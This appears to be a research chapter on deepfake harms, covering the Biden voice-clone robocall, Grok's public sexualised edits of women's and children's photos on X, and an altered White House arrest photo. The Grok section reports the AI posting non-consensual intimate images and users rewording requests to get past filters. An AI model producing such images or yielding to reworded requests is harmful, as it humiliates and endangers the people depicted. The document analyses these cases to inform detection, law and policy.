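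The calls also had several distributors. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, which had the same owners. Life passed many of the calls to Lingo Telecom, a carrier that put them on the public telephone network. ElevenLabs, the toolmaker, allowed clones of politicians only when listeners could tell they were hearing a parody, but this rule didn't stop Carpenter.

Sullivan doesn't fit any of the roles. Nobody cloned her voice, but her number made the fake more believable, and she spent that evening and all of the next day trying to correct it.

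### Which service made the voice?

Pindrop, a company that sells tools for detecting voice fraud, published its analysis on 25 January, two days after the primary. Its chief executive described the method in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). Pindrop removed silence and noise from a 39-second recording, reduced the sound to telephone quality and cut it into 155 quarter-second pieces. A neural network scored each piece from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds, the score dropped below 0.3, Pindrop's threshold for a real voice, and stayed there.

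To find the source, Pindrop turned the recording into a list of numbers, which it calls a fakeprint, and compared this with 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems. It concluded with "99% likelihood" that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". A rival service that used some of the same software could therefore have left the same traces. Balasubramaniyan gives no figure for how often the method picks the wrong system, so it is hard to know how far to trust the 99% figure. Like the video tracers, the method can have trouble with a system that is new to it.

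The traces were strongest in words such as "preference" and "difference", whose hissing consonants are hard to fake, and in phrases Biden had probably never said, such as the instruction to press two. They were weak in "What a bunch of malarkey", which Balasubramaniyan notes Biden says a lot. The phrase Kramer chose to get people's attention was therefore among the hardest to recognise as fake.

*Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that Bloomberg's reporters ran ElevenLabs' detection tool on a copy of the recording from the attorney general's office. The tool gave only a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. When they used a version cleaned up by Pindrop, the tool gave an 84% match. Anyone who stopped after the first test would have wrongly ruled ElevenLabs out. The tool worked reliably only on the original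 file, and at that point people had only recordings of a phone call.

Pindrop reports the same 84% from the same tool, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, also ran a copy of the call through the tool and concluded that ElevenLabs' software was the likely source. Carpenter's account a month later confirmed that it was.

Knowing the service still left a great deal of audio to search. ElevenLabs had generated more than 100 years of it in the previous 12 months, equivalent to about 80 million clips the length of the Biden message. Only the company could search its records for the user, and it apparently did. A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs had traced the clip and suspended the account.

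Customers needed a credit card to clone a voice, so ElevenLabs may well have had the account holder's name. It isn't clear whether the company gave it to the authorities. On 6 February, the attorney general's office still could not confirm that the recording came from ElevenLabs, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). The name would probably have led investigators to Carpenter first, and they would have needed him, or his messages and payment records, to get to Kramer.

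### Following the calls back

Carpenter said in a court declaration that Kramer had told him the calls were impossible to trace because the number was "spoofed", meaning that recipients saw a false one.

A false caller number does little to prevent a traceback. A phone call usually passes through several companies, and each one records which company handed it the call. Investigators start with the recipient's carrier, which can look up the call by its time and the number that received it. That carrier identifies the company before it in the chain, which identifies the one before that, until investigators reach a carrier that took the call directly from a customer. The method works the same way for cloned and human voices because it doesn't depend on the content of the call.

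In the United States, a consortium called the Industry Traceback Group does this work. Two call-screening services, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped the attorney general's office find examples of the Biden call, and the office asked the group to trace them. The group identified Lingo as the first carrier for many of the calls, and Lingo identified Life as its customer. The attorney general named Life publicly on 6 February.

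Investigators now knew which company had supplied the equipment, but not who the client was. They learned this from Life's reply to a subpoena, dated 7 February. The FCC cites the reply as its source that Voice Broadcasting had used Life's equipment and that Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer. The public learned Kramer's name 16 days later, when Carpenter spoke to NBC News.

| Step | Audio analysis | Telephone records |
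|---|---|---|
| 1 | ElevenLabs, or a system with similar components | Lingo, the first carrier |
| 2 | A user account, according to an unnamed source | Life, Lingo's customer |
| 3 | Carpenter, presumably | Voice Broadcasting, which used Life's equipment |
| 4 | Kramer, if Carpenter or his records identified him | Kramer, Voice Broadcasting's client |

The public record doesn't rule out an earlier tip from ElevenLabs or someone else. But the FCC uses Pindrop's analysis only to support its finding about the software, and nothing in the order suggests that the analysis led anyone to Kramer.

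Most of the proof that Kramer planned the deception came later, from Kramer himself, as a client's name on a call order would not have been enough. On 25 February he admitted commissioning the call, as Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024) reported, and four days later he gave an interview to state and federal investigators. Investigators also used subpoenas to obtain his emails with the script, the recording and his instructions to Voice Broadcasting.

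### A signature on a false number

American carriers also have a system, called STIR/SHAKEN, for catching false numbers before a call arrives. Since June 2021, the FCC has required most carriers to use it on their internet-based networks. The first carrier sends a signed statement about the call along with it. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and can use the statement to help decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

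The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which it issued against Lingo, explains the three levels of assurance a carrier can give:

| Level | Does the carrier know the customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | No |

Lingo gave level A to all 3,978 Biden calls that the FCC attributed to it. It relied mainly on a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box promising to verify its customers' numbers. Nobody had checked whether Life had any right to use Sullivan's number.

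Lingo first told the FCC that its equipment had applied the top level "inadvertently", then argued that Life's form was enough to justify it. The company also said it had no part in producing the calls and had followed all federal rules and industry standards, according to Fortune (2024).

As with signed records for photos, a genuine signature did not make the statement true. The signature probably did some harm here, since a call signed at level A is less likely to be blocked or flagged.

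The FCC may be too optimistic in arguing that proper checks on customers would probably have exposed the hoax. Lingo knew its customer, so it could apparently have given the calls level B, and carriers don't have to block calls just for having that level. An accurate signature would have removed a false assurance, but many of the calls might still have gone through.

A signature can also help with tracing because it identifies the carrier that signed the call, so an investigator can go straight to that carrier without working back through the others. However, the FCC credits the Traceback Group with finding Lingo and doesn't say the signatures helped. The signatures could not have identified Kramer, who was three steps further back.

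### Penalties and an acquittal

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled it because it considered his conduct deliberate, harmful and egregious. The fine was for displaying a false phone number with intent to defraud and cause harm, which would have been illegal with or without a cloned voice. The FCC also cited his misuse of AI as a reason for a higher penalty.

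The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls the agency had verified. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and agreed to stricter checks on its customers and their phone numbers.

The FCC also ruled on 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, that AI voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In August 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked for a waiver so that, before the midterm elections, it could use AI voices to call mobile phones without prior consent. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

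New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all charges on 13 June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Kramer had admitted arranging the calls, so better tracing would not have changed the verdict.

Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he also argued the state's voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The national Democratic Party had moved New Hampshire from its traditional place in the calendar, but the state had voted early anyway, and Biden's name wasn't on the ballot. The verdict doesn't show which argument, if any, persuaded the jury.

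Kramer's account of his motive has some support. Months after the calls, he told Sullivan he had used her number because he knew she would contact the police and the media, according to the Nashua Telegraph (2025). She did not believe him. The morning after the calls, Kramer sent Carpenter a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and Carpenter said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer told Ramer that he had always planned to come forward, but only after the South Carolina primary in late February.

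The League of Women Voters, which works against voter suppression, and three people who had received the call sued Kramer and the companies Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life. The companies settled in 2025, and Kramer never appeared in court. In October 2025, a magistrate judge recommended ruling against him under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state election laws.

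The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) also explains why the acquittal didn't block the case. The civil claims came under different laws, and the plaintiffs only had to show that their claims were more likely than not to be true, while prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But the judgment is weaker evidence than a verdict after a full trial, because a court treats the factual claims against an absent defendant as true.

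All three voters had realised that the caller wasn't Biden and had voted. They could still win without showing that the fake had worked, because the Voting Rights Act also covers attempts to intimidate voters. Nobody involved in the case seems to have measured how many people stayed at home because of the call.

Each voter was entitled to $500 under the telephone law and $2,000 under the state laws. The magistrate judge recommended tripling this to $7,500 each, or $22,500 in all, because Kramer had acted knowingly. On 21 November 2025, the court ordered him to pay that amount and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer told reporters he would not pay, since a jury had already acquitted him, and he has also refused to pay the $6 million fine.

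The plaintiffs did not sue Carpenter or ElevenLabs, and none of their claims depended on which program made the voice. They could have brought much the same case if Kramer had hired a human impressionist.

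## Grok's edits of women's photos: harm without deception

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began making pictures that hurt people whether or not anyone believed they were real, unlike Kramer's robocall, which could keep a voter at home only if she believed it. They replied to photos others had posted, mostly of women, and asked the chatbot Grok to undress the person or put her in a bikini. Grok's account then posted the edited picture in the same public thread.

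Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes Grok and owned X at the time, released image generation and editing to all users that month, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Use surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) put Grok's output over nine days at more than 4.4 million images, 14 times its output in the previous nine.

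### Counting the images

Published estimates of the sexualised share range from 3% to 65%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January and used a Google model to describe them. In 53% of the images, someone wore minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar results. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh studied the Grok account's output over 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

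Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model detected women and the other classified whether the image was sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and scaled this up to all 4.6 million images from the period:

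$$4.6 \text{ million} \times \frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

In a random sample this large, the sampling error in the total would be only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies about 23,000 overall, but given sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

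CCDH's definition affects its count much more than chance does. It included any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, which would cover Musk's picture of himself. Space Daily pointed out that CCDH also didn't say how many of the images were made without consent.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) is the source of the 3% figure. The researchers collected 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March by having ten accounts load Grok's replies page at random times. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and 50,041 of these could be analysed. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to request intimate imagery of a real person and Grok supplied it. One researcher reviewed all of the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Without the 57 cases in which users presented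 themselves as the person in the picture, the figure is 2.94%.

The difference between 65% and 3% doesn't measure how much the problem shrank. CCDH judged images by what they showed, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Their study also had no data from before xAI's January restrictions for comparison.

### Restrictions, investigations and lawsuits

On 9 January (Conger and colleagues give 8 January), X limited image requests to the Grok account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*.

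Conger and colleagues found that Grok then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also did not cover the separate Grok app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. By 19 March, xAI had limited image generation there to subscribers too.

Fontana and colleagues' data, all from after the January changes, suggest that users found other ways to request sexualised edits. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a request specifically for swimwear, but 54.1% involved some kind of sexualised outfit and 14.7% involved a change of material, such as making a dress transparent.

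Governments acted quickly at first. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later, though both restored access within about three weeks. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the European Commission, the British regulators Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission all opened formal investigations. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

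On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies, including X and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. Both states say the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also claims that releasing the tool without proper protections broke the state's law on trade practices (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The courts have not yet ruled. The company says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

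These lawsuits allege deception by the companies, but neither state's case seems to depend on anyone having mistaken a Grok picture for a real photo.

### The roles in a Grok thread

The creator was often the person depicted, because many users altered pictures that people had posted of themselves. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. These figures cover every kind of request, but they show how easily a stranger could bring Grok into someone else's thread. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure.

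The creator of a photo was not always the person depicted in it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI in March. Their lawsuit describes sexual images that abusers made from one girl's school yearbook and homecoming photos. The girl was depicted in the photos but may have had no say in who published them.

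According to Fontana and colleagues, this kind of abuse used to take four steps. The modifier had to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the image in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, the modifier could do all four with a one-sentence reply. One company was therefore both toolmaker and distributor, whereas the Biden robocall had passed through ElevenLabs and at least three telephone businesses.

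Anyone reading the thread could see the original photo, the request, the name of the account that posted the request, and a reply from an AI account. Detection and source tracing would have added almost no information. Investigators needed more than two weeks to learn as much about the robocall.

### What is left of the model if nobody is deceived?

Grok's edits of women's photos are a serious objection to the three-party model. In the snowy-road example, the harm comes from a consumer believing in a crash that never happened. If a perfect detector had labelled all of Grok's pictures, nobody would have been deceived, but the women in them would still have faced sexualised pictures of themselves in public. The EU's duties to mark and disclose AI content would not have removed those pictures either.

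"I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on X on 5 January, in a post that Conger and colleagues quote. She was objecting to the picture's existence, so a label would not have met her objection. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the EU's ban on such tools through the European Parliament, described their purpose without reference to deception, as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

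Some users coached one another on how to word requests, according to The Guardian's account of a study of roughly 500 posts. In the model, the consumer is the person who needs protection, but here some consumers helped the modifier.

Deception can still matter once a picture leaves the thread, because a classmate or employer who sees only a copy may believe it is real. A label could then limit the damage to the woman's reputation, but it would not relieve her humiliation.

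A defender of the model can reply that the chain still shows where someone could have stepped in. The creator could have kept the photo offline or added a protective perturbation, the toolmaker could have refused the request, and the distributor could have blocked or removed the picture.

The events of January support part of this reply. The number of images rose after the toolmaker opened the feature to everyone and the toolmaker's owner publicised it, and fell after X put the feature behind a paywall. The timing suggests that the toolmaker had much control over the scale of the harm, although other things may have contributed.

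The creator could do much less. A perturbation would have had to work on Grok, and it could not have protected photos already online. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* that several plaintiffs alleged in November that Grok had created naked images from photos taken when they were children. Nobody could have protected those photos against Grok when they were taken.

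The chain helps to locate the defences, but the toolmaker and the distributor are best placed to act, and Pang and colleagues' version gives neither a separate role. Of the three defences they built, detection and tracing were of little use here, and the third required the person at risk to do the work.

### Refusing the request

A filter that looks only for explicit words will miss many of these requests. "Increase the size", "open the top two buttons" or "make it transparent" may be harmless when the picture shows a mannequin or a product. About three-quarters of the cases Fontana and colleagues confirmed combined two or more kinds of change, and some users supplied one picture of a person and another of a costume. The researchers therefore want safeguards to check the whole conversation, including every picture, before Grok posts anything.

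Their own AI model gives a rough idea of how such a check might perform. If X had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped the 1,526 confirmed cases and 1,117 other conversations. The wrongly blocked ones would have been

$$\frac{1{,}117}{50{,}041 - 1{,}526} \approx 2.3\%$$

of all the conversations without a confirmed case. That seems a tolerable price for an entertainment feature, where a mistake costs a user one picture and accuses nobody in public.

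The number of cases the model missed is harder to estimate. Fontana and colleagues tested it on 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged, and it found about 98% of the real cases. This implies about one missed case among the 100 conversations it had cleared. In the full dataset, it cleared more than 47,000. If 1% of those were also real cases, there would be about 470 more, and the true rate would be nearer 4% than 3%. The model might therefore have caught only about three-quarters of the abuse, though one missed case is far too little evidence for a firm estimate.

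People also disagree about what to refuse. The three researchers who labelled the test conversations sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

### Asking for consent

Grok could have asked whether the person in the photo agreed, but a user could have lied. Fontana and colleagues could not verify consent even in the 57 cases where users presented themselves as the person shown.

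A simpler rule would let Grok edit a photo only at the request of the account that posted it. Judging by Bouchaud's figures, this would have stopped most people from using Grok on someone else's post. It would also have stopped harmless jokes, and a determined modifier could have saved the photo and uploaded it himself. The account that posts a photo also may not belong to the person in it. Still, the rule would have restored one of the steps X had removed, and the effect of the paywall suggests small obstacles can matter.

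### Removal under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act became US law on 19 May 2025. The first of its two main parts makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three years for images of minors. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it.

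The second part requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the depicted person or someone acting for her, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. It applies to websites and apps, such as X, that mainly host their users' material, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the duty began only on 19 May 2026, four months after the worst of the Grok episode.

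The law covers an AI fake only if a reasonable person would find it indistinguishable from an authentic picture. This test concerns how the picture looks, so a picture can probably meet it even when readers of the thread know Grok made it. But the picture must also show nudity or certain sexual content, which would exclude an ordinary bikini edit.

It is also unclear who publishes a Grok picture. The user writes the request, but the company's account posts the result, so a court might have to decide whether the user, the company or both are responsible. But the removal duty applies to the platform no matter who posted the picture.

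Removal still depends on the depicted person finding the picture and reporting it. Conger and colleagues' estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, and many people can see and copy an image within 48 hours. Voluntary removal was incomplete even for the worst material, sexualised images of children. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January.

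The legal basis for a removal request can affect whether a platform acts on it. In an earlier experiment, which Fontana and colleagues summarise, researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them in three weeks. It quickly removed the images they reported for copyright infringement. Copyright normally belongs to the person who took the photo, so a woman who posts a selfie may be able to use the faster route, while one whose friend took the picture may not. The removal duty gives the depicted person her own claim, whoever the creator was.

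### Pursuing the modifier

xAI has argued that the people who request illegal images should face the consequences. In July 2026, it sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The British government announced in January that it would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images of people without their consent, which applies even if the modifier never publishes them.

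Action against individuals could prevent a fair amount of this harm because some users do it repeatedly. The 1,526 cases in Fontana and colleagues' data came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended each user after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented 687 cases (45%), assuming nobody opened a new account, but not the 839 first cases.

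A study cited by Fontana and colleagues found that new US regulation had not suppressed activity on three specialised forums where people make such images.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited certain AI systems that make intimate images, video or audio without consent. The ban is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

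A toolmaker breaks the rule if it offers a system intended for making these images. It also breaks the rule if its system has another purpose but will foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical modification, and the toolmaker has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this and correct misuse. Grok is a general-purpose tool, so it would most naturally fall under the second condition.

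The regulation suggests measures such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and checking requests and results. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently less likely, but they need not be perfect. A tool meant to make intimate images must have a reliable way to obtain and prove the depicted person's consent.

Users break the rule if they use a system to make such images. However, the AI Act's duties for users don't apply to people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A business that sells fake nudes is covered, but a teenager who makes one of a classmate probably isn't. He may still be committing a crime under national law.

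| Party | Take It Down Act | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier | Must not knowingly publish the images | Must not make them, unless the use is purely personal |
| Toolmaker | No specific duty to prevent generation | Must not offer a tool meant for this, or one that foreseeably does it without adequate safeguards |
| Distributor | Must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request | No removal duty under the ban |
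| Depicted person | Can demand removal | Can make the use lawful by giving explicit consent |

X and its parent company are caught by both laws because they run the platform and the tool.

The EU ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the outrage. For adults, it covers only realistic images of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the regulation expressly excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. The ban would therefore not apply to most bikini edits or to the bunny suits in Fontana and colleagues' title. Canadian MPs went further in spring 2026 and amended a bill on intimate images to include "nearly nude" ones.

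Toolmakers also have little guidance on which safeguards will be enough. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices do not cover the new bans.

### Models on private computers

A modifier who runs an open model on his own computer avoids most of these defences. The toolmaker can't see his request, refuse it or suspend his account. Training the model before release to refuse such requests may help at first, but people can retrain it. Fontana and colleagues cite research that found many models for making non-consensual images on the sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai.

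In April 2026, while the EU was still negotiating the ban, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, argued that open-source developers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their models. The final regulation partly matches this position. Under it, the way a model was released affects which corrections are considered reasonable, and the original developer isn't responsible for results that require significant technical modification. Someone who retrains a model to undress people and then offers it to the public could be liable as the provider of a new tool.

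Once a modifier publishes the picture, the distributor can remove it and the police can investigate. If he keeps it to himself, they may have nothing to find. Distributors can also refuse to carry advertisements for the tools. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes posts on X that invited people to see a neighbour or "a girl you know" without clothes, and argues that the platform's problem goes well beyond Grok.

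Safeguards in public tools are still useful when private tools exist. Private tools had been available for years before December 2025, and Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Many of those images were much milder than the forum's videos, and an image takes less work to make than a video. Even so, many people who had never bothered with a specialised tool evidently used Grok when they only had to reply to a post.

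## The altered arrest photo of 2026, and what warnings do for viewers

On 22 January 2026, federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. Four days earlier, she had helped lead a protest inside a St. Paul church where one of the pastors was a senior official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. At 10:21 on the morning of the arrest, the X account of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photo of an officer leading a calm-faced Levy Armstrong away.

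At 10:54, the White House's account posted the same scene, altered to show Levy Armstrong sobbing, with her mouth open and tears running down her cheeks. *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest* (Thompson, 2026) gives the times of both posts. The White House didn't disclose the change. By that afternoon the picture had about 2.5 million views, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. Vice President JD Vance had also reposted it by then, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

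### Comparing the two versions

Thompson laid one picture over the other using a verification tool called InVID WeVerify. The officer's body, the background and the blur hiding the officer's face were the same in both, but Levy Armstrong's face was different. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, made his own overlay and also concluded that the White House's version had been manipulated.

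An overlay shows by eye what a program can calculate by subtraction. Once the two pictures line up, the program works out

$$D_i = |A_i - B_i|$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the brightness of pixel $i$ in each version. Compression produces small differences nearly everywhere, but an edit to a face produces large ones there and almost none elsewhere. Two photos taken a few seconds apart would differ in many places, because everyone would have moved. The overlay therefore rules out the innocent explanation that Levy Armstrong started crying between two shots.

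Comparing the two versions doesn't show which one was altered. In principle, someone could have removed the tears from a photo of a crying woman, and somebody had blurred the officer's face in Noem's version, so reporters needed evidence about the arrest itself.

*White House Doctored Photo With AI* (The Intercept, 2026) used image searches to trace the calm version of Levy Armstrong's arrest photo to Noem's posts, and the weeping version to the White House's post half an hour later. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was at the arrest, said she was calm. The next day Levy Armstrong released a video of more than seven minutes, filmed by her husband, that shows agents handcuffing her and leading her to a vehicle. According to *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026), she doesn't appear to cry at any point. The video also shows an agent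 who seems to be filming her. He assures her that the footage won't be on Twitter and adds, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

The video is the best of this evidence because it doesn't depend on the government's files or anyone's memory. NBC News' *White House shares an altered photo of arrested Minnesota protester* reports that a senior White House official then confirmed that the White House had altered the picture, which removed any remaining doubt.

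### What the detection tools added

The Intercept also tried to find out which software had made the change. Its reporters uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy and Noem's photo to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asked it to check for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and The Intercept reported this.

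Google could not reproduce the result and asked the reporters to try again. This time Gemini's response didn't mention SynthID and described the White House picture as "an authentic photograph". In a third test, less than an hour later, the response was that the picture was not made with Google's AI. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes all three answers. The outlet corrected its first story and headline.

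The reporters could not tell whether the first test was a false positive or the third a false negative. The chatbot, rather than the watermark decoder, may also have been at fault. In its second answer, Gemini described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, although the question was about the weeping version. Lead Stories (2026) found in July that Gemini can confuse the results for different pictures in one chat, which could explain that answer but not the other two.

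The New York Times had more success with a detector from Resemble.AI, which classified the White House's version as digitally altered, according to Blavity (2026). The newspaper also used Gemini and Grok to make nearly identical pictures from Noem's photo. This shows how easy the edit would have been, and that the picture's appearance can't identify the tool used.

None of this changed the verdict, but if Noem had not posted the calm version, the first reports might have rested largely on Kushner's word and a tool that gave three answers in one day.

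### The government as creator and modifier

Noem's account published the original photo, so her department was the creator. The White House was the modifier if it used a generative model. Farid told CBS News that it probably had, but nobody outside the White House seems to have established this, so the toolmaker, if there was one, is unknown.

Source tracing would have added little. At best, it could have identified the product used to edit the photo. The public already knew that the White House had made the altered picture and published it under its own name, and only the White House could identify the employee who did the editing.

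A protective perturbation would not have helped either, because it relies on a creator who wants to prevent changes, and here the creator and the modifier belonged to the same government. Levy Armstrong had good reason to object, but she was only the person in the photo, and she had asked the agents not to film her.

A signed record could even have made matters worse. If the White House had signed its version, the signature would have been genuine, and some viewers might have taken it as a guarantee that the photo was unaltered. The warning on X came from other users, who added a note that the photo was altered, according to The Algorithm's *What we've been getting wrong about AI's truth crisis* (2026).

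When reporters asked about the picture, the White House sent them a post by Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, that included the line "The memes will continue." A second official mocked people for asking whether the picture was digitally altered. David Rand, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, said the word "meme" seemed meant to present the picture as a joke and so deflect criticism (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*).

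The defence has some basis, since many people on X saw at once that the picture had been manipulated. But the Republican consultant Zach Henry, who generally praised the White House's online work, told Huamani that people who spend less time online might not understand it as a meme because it looks real. Warnings are meant for these viewers. The people who recognised the manipulation weren't deceived, but they still saw a picture that humiliated Levy Armstrong, much as the readers of a Grok thread did.

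### Warned viewers still use the video

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, on what happens when people know that a video is fake before they watch it. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants watched a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or a moral offence. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. All then answered questions about the person's guilt.

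Participants who had read the warning still relied on the video. Psychologists know this pattern from written misinformation, where a claim keeps shaping people's judgement after they learn it is false. They call it the continued influence effect.

A sceptic could object that the participants knew very little else about the person. Someone who watches a confession and then has to rate guilt may assume that the confession is supposed to count. A warning that the video is fake also doesn't establish that the person is innocent. A fair measure therefore needs a third group, people who never saw the video:

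$$c = \frac{g_{\text{video}} - g_{\text{warned}}}{g_{\text{video}} - g_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $g$ is each group's average guilt rating and $c$ is the share of the video's influence that the warning removes. Suppose people rate guilt at 30 out of 100 without the video, 70 after watching it and 50 after watching it with a warning. Then $c$ is 20/40, or 0.5. If the warning removed all of the video's influence, $c$ would be 1.

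The two experiments in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, published in August 2026, point to a value between 0 and 1. Participants saw a fake video of a witness accusing someone. A warning made them rate the video as less reliable and more likely to be fake, but only partly reduced its effect on their judgements of guilt.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the warning by undermining the witness's credibility, but in the second experiment the warning lowered guilt judgements more when the witness seemed highly credible. This may be because the credible witness had also produced higher guilt scores, leaving more influence for the warning to remove.

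These participants had largely accepted that the video was fake, but they still held part of what it had led them to believe about a person. The warning would have counted as a success in a study that measured only whether people thought the video was fake. Most detection research in this field doesn't measure viewers' beliefs at all, only whether the program got the answer right.

Deepfakes seem to have some effects even on viewers who don't believe them. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the experimental evidence, describes work by Hameleers and colleagues in which deepfakes of politicians lowered viewers' opinions of them even when the viewers did not rate the videos as credible.

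Whether the altered picture makes Levy Armstrong look guilty matters because she faces criminal charges. Kushner told CBS News that the picture would prejudice potential jurors. Two defence lawyers who spoke to The Intercept were less sure. Jeffrey Lichtman thought some people might read her apparent fear as guilt, while Ron Kuby did not expect any judge to dismiss the charges or impose a serious penalty over it. In early November 2026, the court was still hearing motions from the 38 defendants, all of whom have pleaded not guilty, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026).

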